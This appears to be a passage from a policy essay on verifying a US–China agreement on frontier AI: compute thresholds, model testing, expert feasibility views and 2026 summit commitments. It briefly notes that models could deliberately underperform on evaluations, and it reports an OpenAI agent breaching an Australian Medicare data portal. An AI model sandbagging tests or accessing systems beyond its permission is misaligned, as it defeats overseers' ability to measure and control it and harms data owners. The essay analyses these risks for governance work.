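*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, goes furthest. It would have states ban research that makes AI training more efficient or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the most direct answer to the objection, but it is also the hardest part of the treaty to check, because such research may need only two researchers, a whiteboard and a few small experiments, whereas a banned training run needs a building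 full of chips. Inspectors would depend mostly on people reporting their colleagues.

The objection is weaker against an agreement that aims only to prevent surprise. If both sides use the best methods available, the larger training run will usually still produce the more capable model, so knowing who is running the largest ones remains useful. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that frontier development still needed thousands of chips despite more efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1. However, one side could keep a better algorithm secret, and counting chips would not reveal it.

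### Why inspectors would still have to test models

A perfect record of a training run might show that training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and what data the model learned from, but not whether the model could help someone break into a power station. If a rule restricts what developers may do with a model that has this ability, somebody has to evaluate the model.

Verifying how a state used its chips would make evaluations of its models more trustworthy in some ways. Inspectors could confirm that they had the model the chips produced and that the state was not keeping a stronger one elsewhere. A secure enclave could run the test without revealing the questions or the weights. But testers could still fail to draw out a model's full capabilities or be misled by deliberate underperformance. An agreement between rivals would add another problem, because each state might prefer its own models to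 seem weak.

The two countries would also need to use similar tests, or at least respect each other's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks sharing approaches to testing could be one of the most valuable results of US–Chinese talks, especially for abilities such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. It describes frontier AI safety research as a newer field in China than in the United States. A good test for pathogen design may contain dangerous knowledge, so the two governments could probably share their testing methods more easily than the test questions.

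### How feasible the experts think it is

Published judgements range from workable to impossible, partly because they answer different questions.

Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, concluded in July 2025 that there are workable ways to verify some international agreements. Their scheme covers large data centres, which inspectors can visit, and depends on hardware that still has to be built and installed. They were much more doubtful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expected severe political obstacles. Armies would not let rivals examine the software in their drones, for example.

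The UN board considered it technically feasible for developers to file notices of large training runs and for chip providers to confirm those notices. It found no consensus on whether checks built into the hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while some experts thought it could not be done. The board expected the more sophisticated checks to take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips, and suggested starting with self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify.

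Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and could outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but a plausible outline doesn't show that the equipment would survive an attack by an intelligence agency. They also wrote that a state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress.

The MIRI draft depends less on new technology, because it relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. DeepSeek's R1, which already existed in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly four times the proposed limit.

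The limit of 16 chips fits the upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations better than the lower one of 10²². Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The owner would then need approval to continue, but no monitor would be in a position to notice the run. Sixty groups with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ in about a month if they could train together efficiently over the internet, which is much harder than training in one building.

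Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. They conceded that better algorithms could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. They also listed drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI, the end of the American lead, possible leaks of secrets and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They made this assessment in November 2025, and the acceleration in pretraining since then is the kind of change they warned about.

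The most recent assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which roughly correspond to auditors, cryptography and monitored data centres. The group considers these approaches complementary and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity. It calls for research and testing that both countries can trust, and for contact with officials and companies. This is more cautious than the Oxford conclusion, and perhaps more useful to a negotiator, since Chinese as well as American scholars wrote it.

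Together, these judgements suggest that states could start fairly soon with a crude system of declarations, inspectors at the largest sites and national intelligence. They could not yet confirm what ran on a rival's chips without trusting the rival's hardware or seeing its secrets. Nobody has published a tested estimate of how often any complete system would catch a state determined to cheat.

### Whether governments want to be checked

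Even supporters of verification doubt that better equipment would produce an agreement. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya argues for much more research but concedes that states currently seem to favour acceleration, and that the possibility of verification alone will probably not change this. The case for doing the work now is that leaders may one day become alarmed and have little time. Nuclear specialists similarly advise preparing before a political opening appears.

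The test case in War on the Rocks depends on what each government believes about the AI race. If both expect development to continue and think a small lead will soon disappear, advance warning is worth having. If either thinks a large enough lead would be decisive and lasting, it will prefer secrecy, however good the taps and meters are.

Chinese leaders have spoken more warmly about coordination than American ones. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to work together on the dangers of AI and keep people in charge of it. Donald Trump opposed global rules that he thought could hold AI back. But Xi did not call for taps or foreign inspectors, and his support for coordination does not mean that China would consent to inspection.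 A government that is behind in chips may also have more to gain from limiting the leader and more to hide about where it got its own chips.

### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development. According to amodo, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools that would help humanity deliberately pace automated AI development. The request was for verification tools, and it did not commit any company or government to anything an outsider could check.

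Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the planned discussion of AI safety between the United States and China as one of the main results of the summit in Beijing in May. The first session took place in September, and China's commerce ministry placed it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can arrange a meeting on AI, but other people would have to open a data centre to inspectors.

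Expectations for the Washington summit later that month were low. Trump wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and said China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The governments then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither passage on AI mentions any checking. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

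The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other, a quick message might prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the receiving state would have only the sender's word for what had happened, and no way to know about incidents that the sender had not disclosed or discovered. A government also can't warn another about incidents that its own companies haven't reported. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, Australia's government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

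EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should follow an alert. The second exchange was due that month, but the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that, by his own account, they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Nobody can check compliance with a guardrail that the parties haven't defined. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, which gives Chinese owners another reason to be secretive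 about the chips they have.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he spoke of "major" military actions, which is a much narrower promise. An air-defence system that shoots down a missile by itself might satisfy the narrower promise while breaking the broader one.

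Bessent didn't say how the promise could be checked, and it is hard to think of a good way. A rival can see that an attack has happened, but not whether an officer approved it or how carefully. The promise may hold anyway. Few commanders want a machine to start a war without their approval, so each government may gain little by breaking it. The temptation to break it would be greater in a fast-moving conflict, because a system that waits for a person's approval might lose to one that doesn't.

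Other governments have made slightly stronger written commitments. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Outside testing is the only means of checking in any of these commitments, but a signatory could decide that testing was not appropriate and skip it without breaking its promise. The text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

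Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He left the design of the checks to the negotiators. The most optimistic estimate that the UN's own advisers cited for checks built into hardware was two years, so a framework that met his deadline would probably have to begin with declarations, auditors and human inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
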